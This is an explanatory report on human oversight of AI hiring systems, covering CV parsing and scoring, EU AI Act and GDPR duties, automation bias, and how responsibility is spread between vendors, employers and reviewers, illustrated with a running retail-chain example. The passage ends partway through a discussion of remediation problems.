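# Human oversight of AI hiring systems and how responsibility for it can be shared

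## How AI hiring systems work and who takes part in running them

An AI hiring system is software that uses machine learning or a language model to find, score, rank, interview or reject job applicants. Employers use these systems because a vacancy can draw more applications than their staff have time to read, or because skills are scarce and few suitable people apply. Many buy the system from a vendor, a company that builds or supplies all or part of it, and the vendor may use another company's language model. Because these systems affect who gets work, the European Union's AI Act requires people to monitor them and step in when something goes wrong. People disagree about who should do this and how much they can achieve.

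Surveys disagree about how common the systems are. SHRM, a professional association for human-resources (HR) staff, ran a survey in December 2025. Its report, *State of AI in HR* (2026), found that 27% of respondents' organisations used AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. The figure is rough because SHRM drew on its own panel, did not weight the answers, and gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. An SHRM blog post, *How AI Is Reshaping Talent Acquisition in 2026?* (2026), cites 51% from the association's 2025 report on hiring trends, so the two surveys probably counted different things. Larger organisations were more likely to use AI somewhere in HR, with 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees doing so, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive more applications, so applicants probably encounter AI hiring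 systems more often than the share of employers using them suggests.

### From sourcing to the final decision

Hiring can start before anyone applies, with sourcing, in which a recruiter looks for people who might want the job. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals about AI hiring tools. In LinkedIn's sourcing tool, the recruiter enters a search, a job posting or the profile of an ideal candidate, and the software returns a ranked list of people. Some of the recruiters distrusted the data behind the matches and wanted more control over them.

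*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics and staff of an Italian bank, divides the screening of applications into steps. The first is CV parsing, in which software extracts structured fields, such as employers, dates and degrees, from CVs that each applicant has laid out differently. Mistakes here are easy to miss because a model can produce a record in exactly the right format and still get the contents wrong. On this problem, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, cites ResumeBench, a test of 24 language models on 2,500 synthetic CVs in five languages.

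The system then converts the parsed CV and the job description into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A common way to score the match is cosine similarity:

cos(c, j) = (c · j) / (‖c‖ ‖j‖)

Here c is the applicant's vector and j the job's, and a value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. Older systems counted weighted keywords, which made them easier to inspect but poor at recognising synonyms. Some newer ones prompt a language model for a rating instead of using the formula. All of these systems then rank applicants by score. A high score shows that a CV resembles the job description or the CVs of people whom employers favoured in the past, but not how well the person would do the job.

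The cut-off score turns the ranking into a decision, since applicants below it may be rejected before any recruiter opens their file. An employer can fix it in advance, for example at 70 out of 100, or set it at whatever score the 50th-ranked applicant receives. Separate filters may remove people who lack a work permit or a required licence. Zhao and Wei warn against treating missing information as a failed requirement, since an applicant whose CV doesn't mention a permit may still have one.

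An error early in this chain limits what anyone can correct later. If the parser misses a qualification and the applicant falls below the cut-off as a result, even a perfect reviewer of the shortlist will never see her application.

Applicants who pass may face an automated assessment or interview, though some employers use these earlier. Li and colleagues describe written tasks, games that measure traits or reasoning, and one-way video interviews in which applicants record answers to set questions. Voice software can now conduct the interview itself. In a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, which Zhao and Wei summarise, a recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. There were 12% more job offers with the AI interviewer than with the human one, and 18% more people started work and stayed at least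 a month. Human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The jobs were mostly entry-level service work at one firm, so the result may not apply to other occupations.

In the pipeline that Punzi and colleagues describe, HR professionals make the final choice from the shortlist, but a person may not have decided who was left off it. *Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, draws on talks with more than 30 employers. It concludes that many of them were probably letting software make some decisions without meaningful human involvement. Because the employers volunteered, the finding can't reliably show how common this is among employers in general. It does suggest that employers can misjudge their own hiring processes. *When the computer says no*, by the law firm Blake Morgan, explains that many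 employers thought the software merely supported their staff. A hiring manager who simply shortlists the highest-scoring candidates is not meaningfully involved in the decision.

### What language models and recruiting agents have changed

An employer or vendor can now give a language model a CV and a job description and get back an extracted work history, a comparison and a rating in a single exchange. Combining these steps makes it harder to trace the source of a wrong score. Punzi and colleagues also note that when a vendor builds on another company's model, an update to that model may shift applicants' scores even though neither the vendor nor the employer has changed anything.

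Zhao and Wei reserve the term "recruiting agent" for systems that keep track of a case, use tools such as web search, and choose the next step based on the result of the previous one. An agent might clarify what a job requires, search several databases, merge the profiles that seem to belong to one person, and draft a message to that person. Merging alone creates a new kind of error, because the agent can combine two people with the same name into one candidate.

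What an AI hiring system is permitted to do is separate from what it is capable of doing. Zhao and Wei distinguish permission to observe, to recommend, to prepare an action for someone's approval, and to carry the action out. The system went no further than recommending in 27 of the 40 works they reviewed, and it acted directly in only two, by messaging applicants or interviewing them. None of the 40 established that software can safely make the final employment decision. Zhao and Wei chose the works for variety, so the counts don't show how common each level of permission is in the market. Everyday use looks more modest. SHRM found that AI in HR mostly does routine work such as parsing CVs, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements.

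### The lifecycle and the people in it

For example, a retail chain hiring warehouse supervisors might buy a CV parser from one vendor and a ranking model from another, connect them, and set its own cut-off score of 70 out of 100. The system would reject everyone who scored below 70, and a recruiter would read the remaining CVs.

The lifecycle of an AI hiring system runs from specification and training, through purchase, configuration, use and updates, to retirement. Several groups are involved before the first CV arrives, and others join later.

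| Stage | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and training | Developers decide what the system should predict and train it on CVs, job descriptions or past hiring records | Data suppliers, model developers, vendors |
| Purchase | The employer compares products, asks for test results and signs contracts | HR staff, compliance and ethics staff, workers' representatives, vendors |
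| Configuration | The employer connects the components, enters the job criteria and sets the cut-off score | HR staff, recruiters, vendors |
| Use | The system scores applicants and recruiters act on the scores | Applicants, recruiters, hiring managers |
| Monitoring and updates | Vendors release new versions, and people inside and outside the employer check the results | Vendors, model developers, compliance and ethics staff, auditors, regulators |
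| Retirement | The employer switches the system off and keeps or deletes its records | HR staff, compliance staff, vendors |

Each party involved in an AI hiring system controls and sees only part of it. Data suppliers, such as job boards, provide the records used to train a model. Model developers train the underlying model, and platform vendors turn it into a product that an HR department can use. Workers' representatives are works councils, trade unions and others entitled to speak for an employer's staff. How early they have a say depends on the country and on what they have negotiated. Auditors test the system or the employer's procedures, while regulators can investigate and, in many places, impose penalties. Applicants supply the CVs and are affected by the resulting decisions.

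The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. What it calls a "provider" is roughly the vendor, and a "deployer" is roughly the employer that uses the system. As Punzi and colleagues read the Act, a vendor that builds a hiring product on someone else's general-purpose model must make sure the finished product complies. The employer has to tell applicants what part the system played in a decision and explain the decision if they ask.

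Within an employer, the people who run recruitment often do not govern the software. In SHRM's survey, legal and compliance departments most often led AI governance and oversight, at 37%. In 52% of organisations, the HR department had no direct or shared role in the overall AI strategy.

### What human oversight means

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. An overseer is a person an organisation has assigned to do it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from 20 researchers in fields from psychology to law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation has to designate and train people for oversight because it does not come about incidentally. They divide oversight into layers that range from single outputs to legal compliance, and they separate it from the task being overseen. The recruiter at the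 retail chain who works through the shortlist is doing the task. She becomes an overseer only if the chain also gives her the job of catching the system's errors and the power to act on them.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, uses the common distinction between "in the loop" oversight, where a person takes part in every decision, and "on the loop" oversight, where a person supervises the running system and intervenes only when needed. At the retail chain, in-the-loop oversight would mean that a recruiter examines each proposed rejection and confirms or reverses it before the applicant hears anything. With on-the-loop oversight, the rejections would go out while someone checks the week's results and can pause the system.

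The two arrangements reveal different errors. A recruiter who opens an individual file may notice that the parser has left out one of the applicant's jobs. She is unlikely to notice that women pass less often than men, because that pattern appears only in the totals.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to the retail chain, and that 40 of the men and 30 of the women score at least 70. The selection rate is the share of a group that advances, here 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women. The impact ratio compares a group with the one that does best:

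impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

The ratio for the women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The chain's cut-off should therefore be examined more closely.

This ratio does not prove discrimination. Two more women above the cut-off would have raised it to exactly 0.8, and with groups of 100, a gap of this size could be due to chance. A standard test of two proportions gives a z-value of about 1.5, while statisticians usually look for about 2. With the same rates and 1,000 applicants in each group, z would be about 4.7, and chance would be a poor explanation. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, which may differ between the groups in either direction.

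The employer can change the ratio by moving the cut-off, without altering either vendor's product. If a cut-off of 60 let through 60 men and 51 women, the ratio would be 0.85. Disparities also compound across stages. If women pass both the CV screen and the interview at 0.85 times the men's rate, each stage satisfies the rule, but the ratio across both is about 0.72. Zhao and Wei report an audit by Galdón-Clavell of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, which found disparities by age and salary that overall parity had concealed. The records did not include qualifications, so the audit could not identify what had caused the disparities.

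In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO advises employers to ask developers about their bias tests and to consider monthly reviews.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the chain traces part of the gap to the parser, which discards any job held before a long career break. A woman with eight years' experience who took time off to raise a child appears in the system with only three years. She scores 64 and is rejected. An HR manager had heard of similar cases a month earlier and left the system running.

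Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and could have done. The HR manager plausibly does, since she had a warning and could have paused the rejections. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The chain's HR director may have to account for the rejection to the board or a regulator even if she did not know about the parser's fault. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or correct a harm. A court might order the chain to compensate the applicant without finding that any one employee behaved badly. The chain might then try to recover the money from the parser's vendor under their contract.

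## The case for one named human reviewer

If the retail chain had named a recruiter in its rejection letter, the applicant it rejected at 64 points could have written to that recruiter and listed the jobs she held before her career break. The recruiter could have opened her original CV, seen that the parser had discarded five years of experience, and reversed the rejection. Without a named reviewer, she might reach only a helpdesk, whose staff can see her score but can't change it.

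A named reviewer gives applicants someone to appeal to. A person can also consider circumstances the software wasn't built to handle. In *Better together?*, a study of human oversight and fairness in EU law, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) call this empathy and argue that it can lead to fairer outcomes. For example, a recruiter can ask what an applicant did during a career break.

When one named person is responsible for review, the HR director also knows whom to train, whose time to protect and whom to ask when a complaint arrives. If the whole recruitment team is responsible instead, each member can assume that a colleague has checked the rejections.

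Finally, a named reviewer makes it harder to blame the software. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and the prospect of a penalty can't deter it. Corrêa and colleagues argue that putting people in charge of such systems keeps someone answerable for unfair results. A recruiter who signs a rejection has to give her own reasons and can't just cite the system's score. Knowing this may make her more careful from the start. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists a person's accountability for the outcome among the factors that psychologists link to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

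All of this depends on the reviewer's power to overrule the system. If she can only forward complaints, the applicant can contact her, but she can't change the decision.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the work of human oversight between the vendor and the employer. Under Article 14, a vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor identifies oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, then builds each one into the product or leaves it to the employer. For example, the vendor might build a screen that shows the original CV beside the parsed record, and instruct the employer to check a sample of rejections each week.

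Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

The last two provide much of the legal support for a named reviewer. They cover individual rejections and the system as a whole, so an overseer who finds a faulty parser should have a way to stop it from rejecting more people.

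Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The chain therefore can't meet this duty by assigning oversight to a vendor as a firm or to a second piece of software. The Act supports giving a reviewer real authority, but it doesn't require a single, publicly named reviewer, because Article 26(2) doesn't limit the number of overseers to one and neither provision entitles applicants to know their names.

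These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems, although data protection law already does. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That date still stood in early October 2026.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

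Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's introductory text includes online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Explicit consent is one exception, but an employer that relies on it must still let the applicant ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

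EU data protection authorities anticipated that an employer might try to avoid the article by having a recruiter click "confirm" on every rejection. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the authorities' joint working party required a reviewer with "the authority and competence to change the decision", and contrasted such a review with a "token gesture".

The EU Court of Justice went further in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone whose loan application a lender then refused. The Court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan.

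Corrêa and colleagues read the ruling as confirming that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier read it more strictly. They argue that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, because the Court looked at the whole process of granting the loan. On that reading, an employer could comply with Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act and still fall under the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions.

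Under the stricter reading, appointing a reviewer may not be enough. If the chain's recruiter rejects everyone below 70 simply because they are below 70, her unused power to overrule the system may not change how the law treats the rejections. The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to ranked CVs is an inference, though the two processes are similar. An employer would be safer legally if it could show that the reviewer forms her own judgement, for instance by having her record her reasons. A count of how often she overrules the system would be weak evidence, because she would rarely need to overrule an accurate one.

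The UK loosened its rules on automated hiring decisions in February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect, according to Maxwell's *You're Hired*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon. Employers may automate these decisions if they have a valid reason and put safeguards in place, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). They must also tell candidates how to challenge a decision and request a human review, as DIGIT, a technology news site, reported.

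*Recruitment rewired* describes the ICO's work on these systems as part of a strategy the regulator published in June 2025. The ICO plans to examine how major employers and recruitment platforms use automated decisions, checking for risks such as discrimination and poor transparency, and to hold employers to account if they fail to respect people's information rights. Its finding about decisions made without meaningful human involvement matters to the case for a named reviewer, because an employer that believes its recruiters already make every decision has little reason to appoint someone to review the software's decisions.

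A review on request also comes after the decision. It would help the applicant with the career break only if she suspected a mistake, and a standard rejection letter would not include the parsed record. To catch errors that nobody complains about, the employer would have to let the reviewer examine rejections before they go out.

### A recruiter with 200 ranked CVs

Legal authority does not guarantee that a reviewer can do the job well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements for an overseer: causal power over the system and its effects, knowledge of the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

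The retail chain had 200 applicants, of whom 70 reached the cut-off. Suppose it now puts one recruiter in charge of reviewing all 200 ranked CVs and gives her four hours, or 72 seconds per CV.

**Causal power.** The recruiter has some power over individual cases because she can move any applicant up or down the list. But if the system emails rejections as soon as it calculates the scores, 130 applicants receive theirs before she begins. The chain could fix this by holding the emails until she approves them. She still can't repair the parser, which belongs to a vendor. At most she can stop the chain from using it, and if that requires the HR director's consent, the director has the more important power.

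To find the missing jobs, the recruiter has to compare the original CV with the parsed record, which will often take more than 72 seconds. At five minutes each, 200 CVs would take almost 17 hours. Even then, she would need the group totals to see the gap between men and women.

She would also have to decide what the totals mean. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example with a gap of the same size, in which the vendor has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest rate. The gap breaks that promise, but the overseer doesn't have to judge fairness by the vendor's threshold. EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' assessments than on fixed statistics, so a recruiter without legal training would probably need advice.

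A recruiter may know that she should read each CV carefully and still start skimming after the first hundred. A score at the top of every file makes it easier to agree with the system than to think again. Shorter sessions would help, and so would hiding the score until she has written down her own view.

**Fitting intentions.** The recruiter may want to treat applicants fairly but also have a target to fill the posts by Friday. If her manager judges her by how quickly she produces a shortlist, every rejected applicant she reconsiders counts against her, and treating applicants fairly conflicts with her interest in keeping her job.

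One recruiter could plausibly meet all four conditions for 200 applicants if she had more time, access to the original CVs and group totals, a hold on the emails, and no penalty for slowing things down. She could not do so for 20,000 applicants, because at five minutes per CV the review would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The case for one reviewer who checks every decision is therefore much stronger for employers with few applicants than for those with many.

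### Doubtful assumptions about overseers

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, examined why human oversight often works badly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* uses the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that overseers must be able to overrule the system when appropriate. They may hesitate to do so if they fear the consequences.

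The table sets the main assumptions about overseers that the EDPS found doubtful beside measures from the same document that could help.

| Doubtful assumption | Reason for doubt | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation does not influence overseers' judgement | A recommendation steers people towards some options and away from others | Train overseers on cases where the system failed, and have them decide before they see its output |
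| Overseers have the authority to decide | They may fear blame for a wrong override or feel unqualified to challenge the system | Make sure that nobody suffers for overruling it |
| Overseers have the means to intervene | The interface may hide information or make changes difficult | Provide usable controls and teach overseers how to use them |
| Overseers know what to do | Many organisations give no clear rules for intervening | Set out procedures, and criteria for cases without an obvious right answer |
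| Overseers are able to do the task | They may be overloaded, distracted or unprepared | Allow enough time and provide stable, healthy working conditions |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Targets may reward speed or profit over fairness | Treat oversight as an essential safeguard and put fundamental rights before profit |

In a setting close to hiring, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result, but heavy workloads, little training and a lack of clear guidelines made this hard. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

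Most of the other cases in the document come from medicine, transport, policing and welfare. They show how oversight can fail, but not how often it fails in recruitment. Experiments on reviewers offer more direct evidence on that question. In one cited by the EDPS, HR and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

The EDPS also doubts that explanations always help, because a simple and convincing explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. The chain's recruiter could be misled in this way if the system adds "limited management experience" beside the score of 64. The explanation fits the parsed record because the parser removed the experience from it.

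Some of the proposed measures would keep a reviewer alert. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images and tell the screeners whether they caught them. An employer could similarly add invented CVs with known parsing errors to the recruiter's queue to learn whether she catches them, though this would give her more work.

The EDPS warns employers against using an overseer as a scapegoat. If the recruiter misses an error, the employer should investigate her workload, training and tools as well as her conduct. As the one clear duty-holder, the recruiter must explain what happened, but she may not be the only person at fault.

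Employers should not use a reviewer to justify buying a defective system, because even a conscientious recruiter can't make a score useful if the method behind it is scientifically unreliable. The EDPS argues that organisations should reject some products outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

### Who controls the causes of automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the vendor to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this places the explicit duty on a company that controls only some of the causes of that bias.

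The vendor controls the interface, how it presents scores, and the instructions. But automation bias can also arise from tiredness, heavy workloads, difficult tasks, poor training and the working environment. The employer controls much of this, yet Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

Suppose the ranking vendor puts a notice on its results screen warning users not to rely too heavily on the scores. The chain then gives its recruiter four hours to review 200 CVs, and she follows the ranking because she has no time to do anything else. The vendor can point to its notice, and the chain can say it assigned a trained recruiter with authority, but neither has dealt with the workload that caused the problem.

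Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together, so that the "competence, training and support" that the employer owes its overseers includes help against automation bias, as far as the employer controls the causes. They also argue that vendors should have to take effective measures rather than just post a warning. This is a sensible reading, but no court will have tested it on a hiring system before the duties apply. They also want the technical standards accompanying the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the required measures can change as psychologists learn more.

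Even with clearer duties, a breach would be hard to prove. One wrong rejection rarely shows that automation bias influenced the reviewer, since she might have reached the same conclusion on her own. An expert would usually need a series of decisions and information about how she worked. If the system's logs showed that she had confirmed 130 rejections in ten minutes, or about one every five seconds, the case would be much stronger. An applicant who knows the reviewer's name would still need access to records like these.

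Stronger measures against automation bias could harm applicants, as the bias itself can. A vendor worried about the provision might design its product to encourage disagreement, and recruiters might then dismiss accurate scores. The Act doesn't mention the opposite bias, against machines, although psychologists have found that people sometimes distrust an algorithm even after seeing that it is more accurate than a person.

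Corrêa and colleagues identify a related gap in the Act, which does not explicitly require the vendor and the employer to work out the oversight measures together before the employer first uses the system. The vendor chooses most of these measures, but the employer knows more about the jobs, the applicants and the conditions in which its staff work. The Act provides for vendors to monitor their systems after sale, which can give them some of this knowledge. Without this joint work, the burden may fall on the appointed overseer, whom Corrêa and colleagues describe as the last and weakest link in the chain.

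### What someone still has to decide

Punzi and colleagues developed a checklist for recruitment systems built on language models, and it shows how much the Act leaves open. The checklist breaks Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements, with 488 questions for vendors to answer. They have not yet evaluated it in user studies, so it is better evidence of which decisions are involved than of how to make them well.

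Suggestions for who should be responsible for human oversight include a developer, a recruiter or someone in another role. A vendor must also consider whether this person steps in after every critical stage or only at the end. A recruiter who sees only the final ranking may never learn how the parser processed the CVs.

Someone also has to define her powers, including when she should reverse a result and whether she may correct a parsing error herself or only change the ranking. If she stops the system halfway through a batch, someone must decide what happens to the applicants it has already processed, which for the chain could mean reopening 130 rejections.

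The checklist also covers whether more than one person should oversee each case and how to handle any disagreements between them. The chain could choose a single recruiter, but she could not settle most of the remaining questions herself. The vendors would have to tell her what their products can do, and the chain's managers would have to decide how much time and authority to give her. If a vendor builds on a closed language model, even the vendor's own staff may lack the technical information she needs to understand a score.

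## The case that no single person can carry the responsibility

The retail chain's recruiter could reverse a rejection, but she couldn't see or fix what the parser had left out of a record. Giving her more time and a better interface would solve only part of the problem. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that replacing her with someone more senior wouldn't solve the rest, because nobody at the chain or either vendor knew and controlled enough to be responsible for the whole result.

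The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When an AI hiring system rejects someone, several people and companies each have part of that knowledge and control, and their shares change as vendors update their products.
3. Therefore, no single person is responsible for the whole outcome.

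The first premise goes back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under force or in ignorance of the facts. Most later accounts of blame keep some version of both excuses. The second premise is a factual claim about how companies build and buy software, so evidence can count against it. The conclusion is only that no single person is responsible for the whole outcome, so the HR manager who ignored a warning may still deserve blame for her part.

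### Where the argument comes from

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Thompson thought that individuals could still be responsible, which is more hopeful than the argument above. To judge this, he asked whether each official's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused her. He rejected the two easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top, even if she knew nothing, and blaming the organisation as a whole, so that no official has to answer for what she did.

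Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams and companies build large programs on top of each other's work, so a fault is rarely one person's doing. She described three more barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for it. All three could arise at the retail chain. The parser's vendor might call the missing jobs a known bug, the recruiter might cite the score, and the vendor's licence might exclude damages.

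Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a further problem, even if only one company is involved. People can fairly hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible because she can know how it will behave. A learning machine may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either for that behavior. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

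The chain's ranking model could create a gap of this kind. It could have learned from past hiring records that people with unbroken careers got the jobs, without anyone at the vendor writing a rule about career breaks. Capasso, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, call this proxy discrimination, in which neutral-looking information stands in for a protected characteristic. Even with gender deleted from the data, gaps in a CV can disadvantage women, because women more often leave work to care for others.

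But a vendor can foresee a kind of failure even if it cannot predict each score. Capasso and colleagues describe how Amazon's recruiting tool learned from biased historical data and downgraded CVs that mentioned all-women's colleges. Reuters reported on the tool in 2018, so a vendor that now trains a model on past hiring decisions has been warned of this risk. The parser's fault is even easier to foresee, since a tester could have found it with a handful of CVs that contained long breaks. The responsibility gap in hiring is probably narrower than Matthias's argument suggests.

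In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having little control over the system. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although an indicator light had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was shut.

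The recruiter could end up in the same position. If she signs the rejection letters, an angry applicant will find her name long before learning that the chain uses a parser. If she can't stop the rejections, she mainly gives people someone to blame. Elish's comparison doesn't show how often this happens in recruitment, but it explains why adding a person to the process can lead people to assign responsibility less accurately.

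### What each party controls and cannot see

The second premise needs evidence specific to hiring. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research on AI hiring and analyses the EU AI Act and two American laws. It lists what vendors, employers, applicants, auditors and regulators control and where each lacks information. The table applies this analysis to the retail chain and adds separate rows for the recruiter and the job board.

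| Party | What it controls | What it cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Parser vendor | How the software extracts jobs and dates, and when updates go out | How the ranking model uses the records |
| Ranking vendor | The training data and scoring method | Which jobs the parser left out, and who applies to the chain |
| HR managers | The choice of products, the job criteria and the cut-off | The vendors' training data and the details of their methods |
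| Recruiter | Her decisions on the files she opens | Errors in the files she doesn't open, and the totals for men and women |
| Job board | The applicant data it collects | How the chain scores the applicants |
| Auditor | Independent tests of the system | Code and training data that the vendors keep secret |
| Regulator | Investigations and penalties | The running system, since it relies mostly on documents and complaints |
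| Applicant | Her CV and her decision to complain | The parsed record, the score and the cut-off |

Even a conscientious engineer may not look beyond her own part. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research suggesting that developers feel work outside their own module is beyond their control. The engineer who maintains the parser might therefore think of a missing job as a small loss of accuracy, without considering that another company's model will reject the applicant because of it.

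Some of the gaps in the right-hand column are easier to close than others. The chain could send the vendors its results each month and negotiate for access to test their products. A vendor that refuses to show an auditor its method is protecting a trade secret, and it could choose to share it. If both vendors and the chain gave an auditor access, she could send the same test CVs through every stage and compare the results. Sharma and Molamohammadi's claim that no single actor could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the parties cooperated fully, therefore seems too strong, and they recommend an audit of the combined system themselves. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that usually nobody can see enough to do this today, and few laws or contracts oblige anyone to provide the access needed.

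Employers also share vendors, which limits what a reviewer at any one of them can notice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, were using algorithms from the vendor HireVue in May 2023. If an applicant applies to three employers that use the same product, a weakness in it could lead all three to reject her, but each employer's reviewer would see only one rejection. The vendor might be able to detect the pattern if its contracts let it compare applicants across customers.

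### Four ways in which responsibility becomes tangled

Sharma and Molamohammadi use the term "convolution" for the tangles that arise when several companies supply parts of one system. They describe four.

Evaluation convolution occurs when the components together produce a bias that testing them separately can't reveal. If the chain's ranking model awards two points for each year of experience, the five years that the parser discarded would have earned the applicant with the career break another ten points, enough to pass with 74.

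Each party could have tested its own part honestly and found nothing wrong. The parser's vendor may have measured accuracy on typical CVs, few of which contain a long break. The ranking vendor may have used complete records and found that men and women with the same experience received the same scores. The chain applied one cut-off to everyone. Yet a cut-off of 60 would have let the applicant through despite the parser's error, and so would a ranking model that gave less weight to years of experience.

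The vendors may also have different ideas of fairness. A parser might ignore gender while the ranking model is designed to select men and women at equal rates and the employer chooses a cut-off that satisfies the four-fifths rule. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each company can meet its own standard while the combined system meets no coherent standard. In the chain's case, ignoring gender does not help women whose earlier jobs have disappeared.

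Testing only the final ranking has a different weakness. Zhao and Wei warn that scores for the final output can conceal failures earlier in the process. If the ranking is good for most applicants, a decent average score could hide the few whose records the parser damaged.

An audit can also miss a disparity by combining too many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues studied assessments from pymetrics, a hiring platform now owned by Harver. General (2026) explains in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* that earlier audits had looked at aggregate outcomes and found no significant racial disparities. The researchers instead compared groups within each position. By their calculation, if Asian job seekers' applications had passed as often as those of the most-selected racial group, about 29,000 more of them would have gone forward. Lichtenberg (2026) reported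 in Fortune that more than a quarter of Black job seekers' applications went to positions where the algorithm's results would trigger federal discrimination scrutiny. These figures cover one platform's recommendations and don't show whom employers eventually hired. Although the aggregate audits missed these large disparities, the researchers were able to find them by changing the level of comparison.

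Attribution convolution begins once someone finds a disparity, because the parties can't tell which component or decision caused it. At the chain, the ranking vendor might blame the incomplete records. The parser's vendor could answer that its software rejects nobody, and both could point to the cut-off. The HR department might reply that the ranking vendor recommended a cut-off of 70 when it set up the product.

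Sharma and Molamohammadi give a fictional example in which, eighteen months into an employer's contract with a vendor, the vendor buys the company that developed its matching model. The version in use no longer matches the one described in the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the system is filtering out some groups disproportionately, nobody can establish whether this began before the purchase or because of it. The cause can be unclear even within one model. Capasso and colleagues note that discrimination may arise when a model learns from its training data or later, when developers adjust its outputs.

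The chain could probably find the cause of its problem. An engineer could correct the parsed records of all 130 rejected applicants by hand, run the ranking model again and count how many reached 70. If the women's selection rate rose to match the men's, the parser would be the most likely cause. She would need the original CVs and the same version of the ranking model. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors may not keep old versions and employers may not record their settings. Better record-keeping would solve part of this problem, but a disparity that depends on several components may still have no single cause.

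Remediation convolution occurs when the party legally required to correct a problem lacks the technical means and depends on another party that has no obligation to coordinate with it. The chain may have to answer for discrimination, but it can't edit the parser's code. The parser's vendor can, but it has no direct relationship with the applicant, and any change would also affect its other customers.

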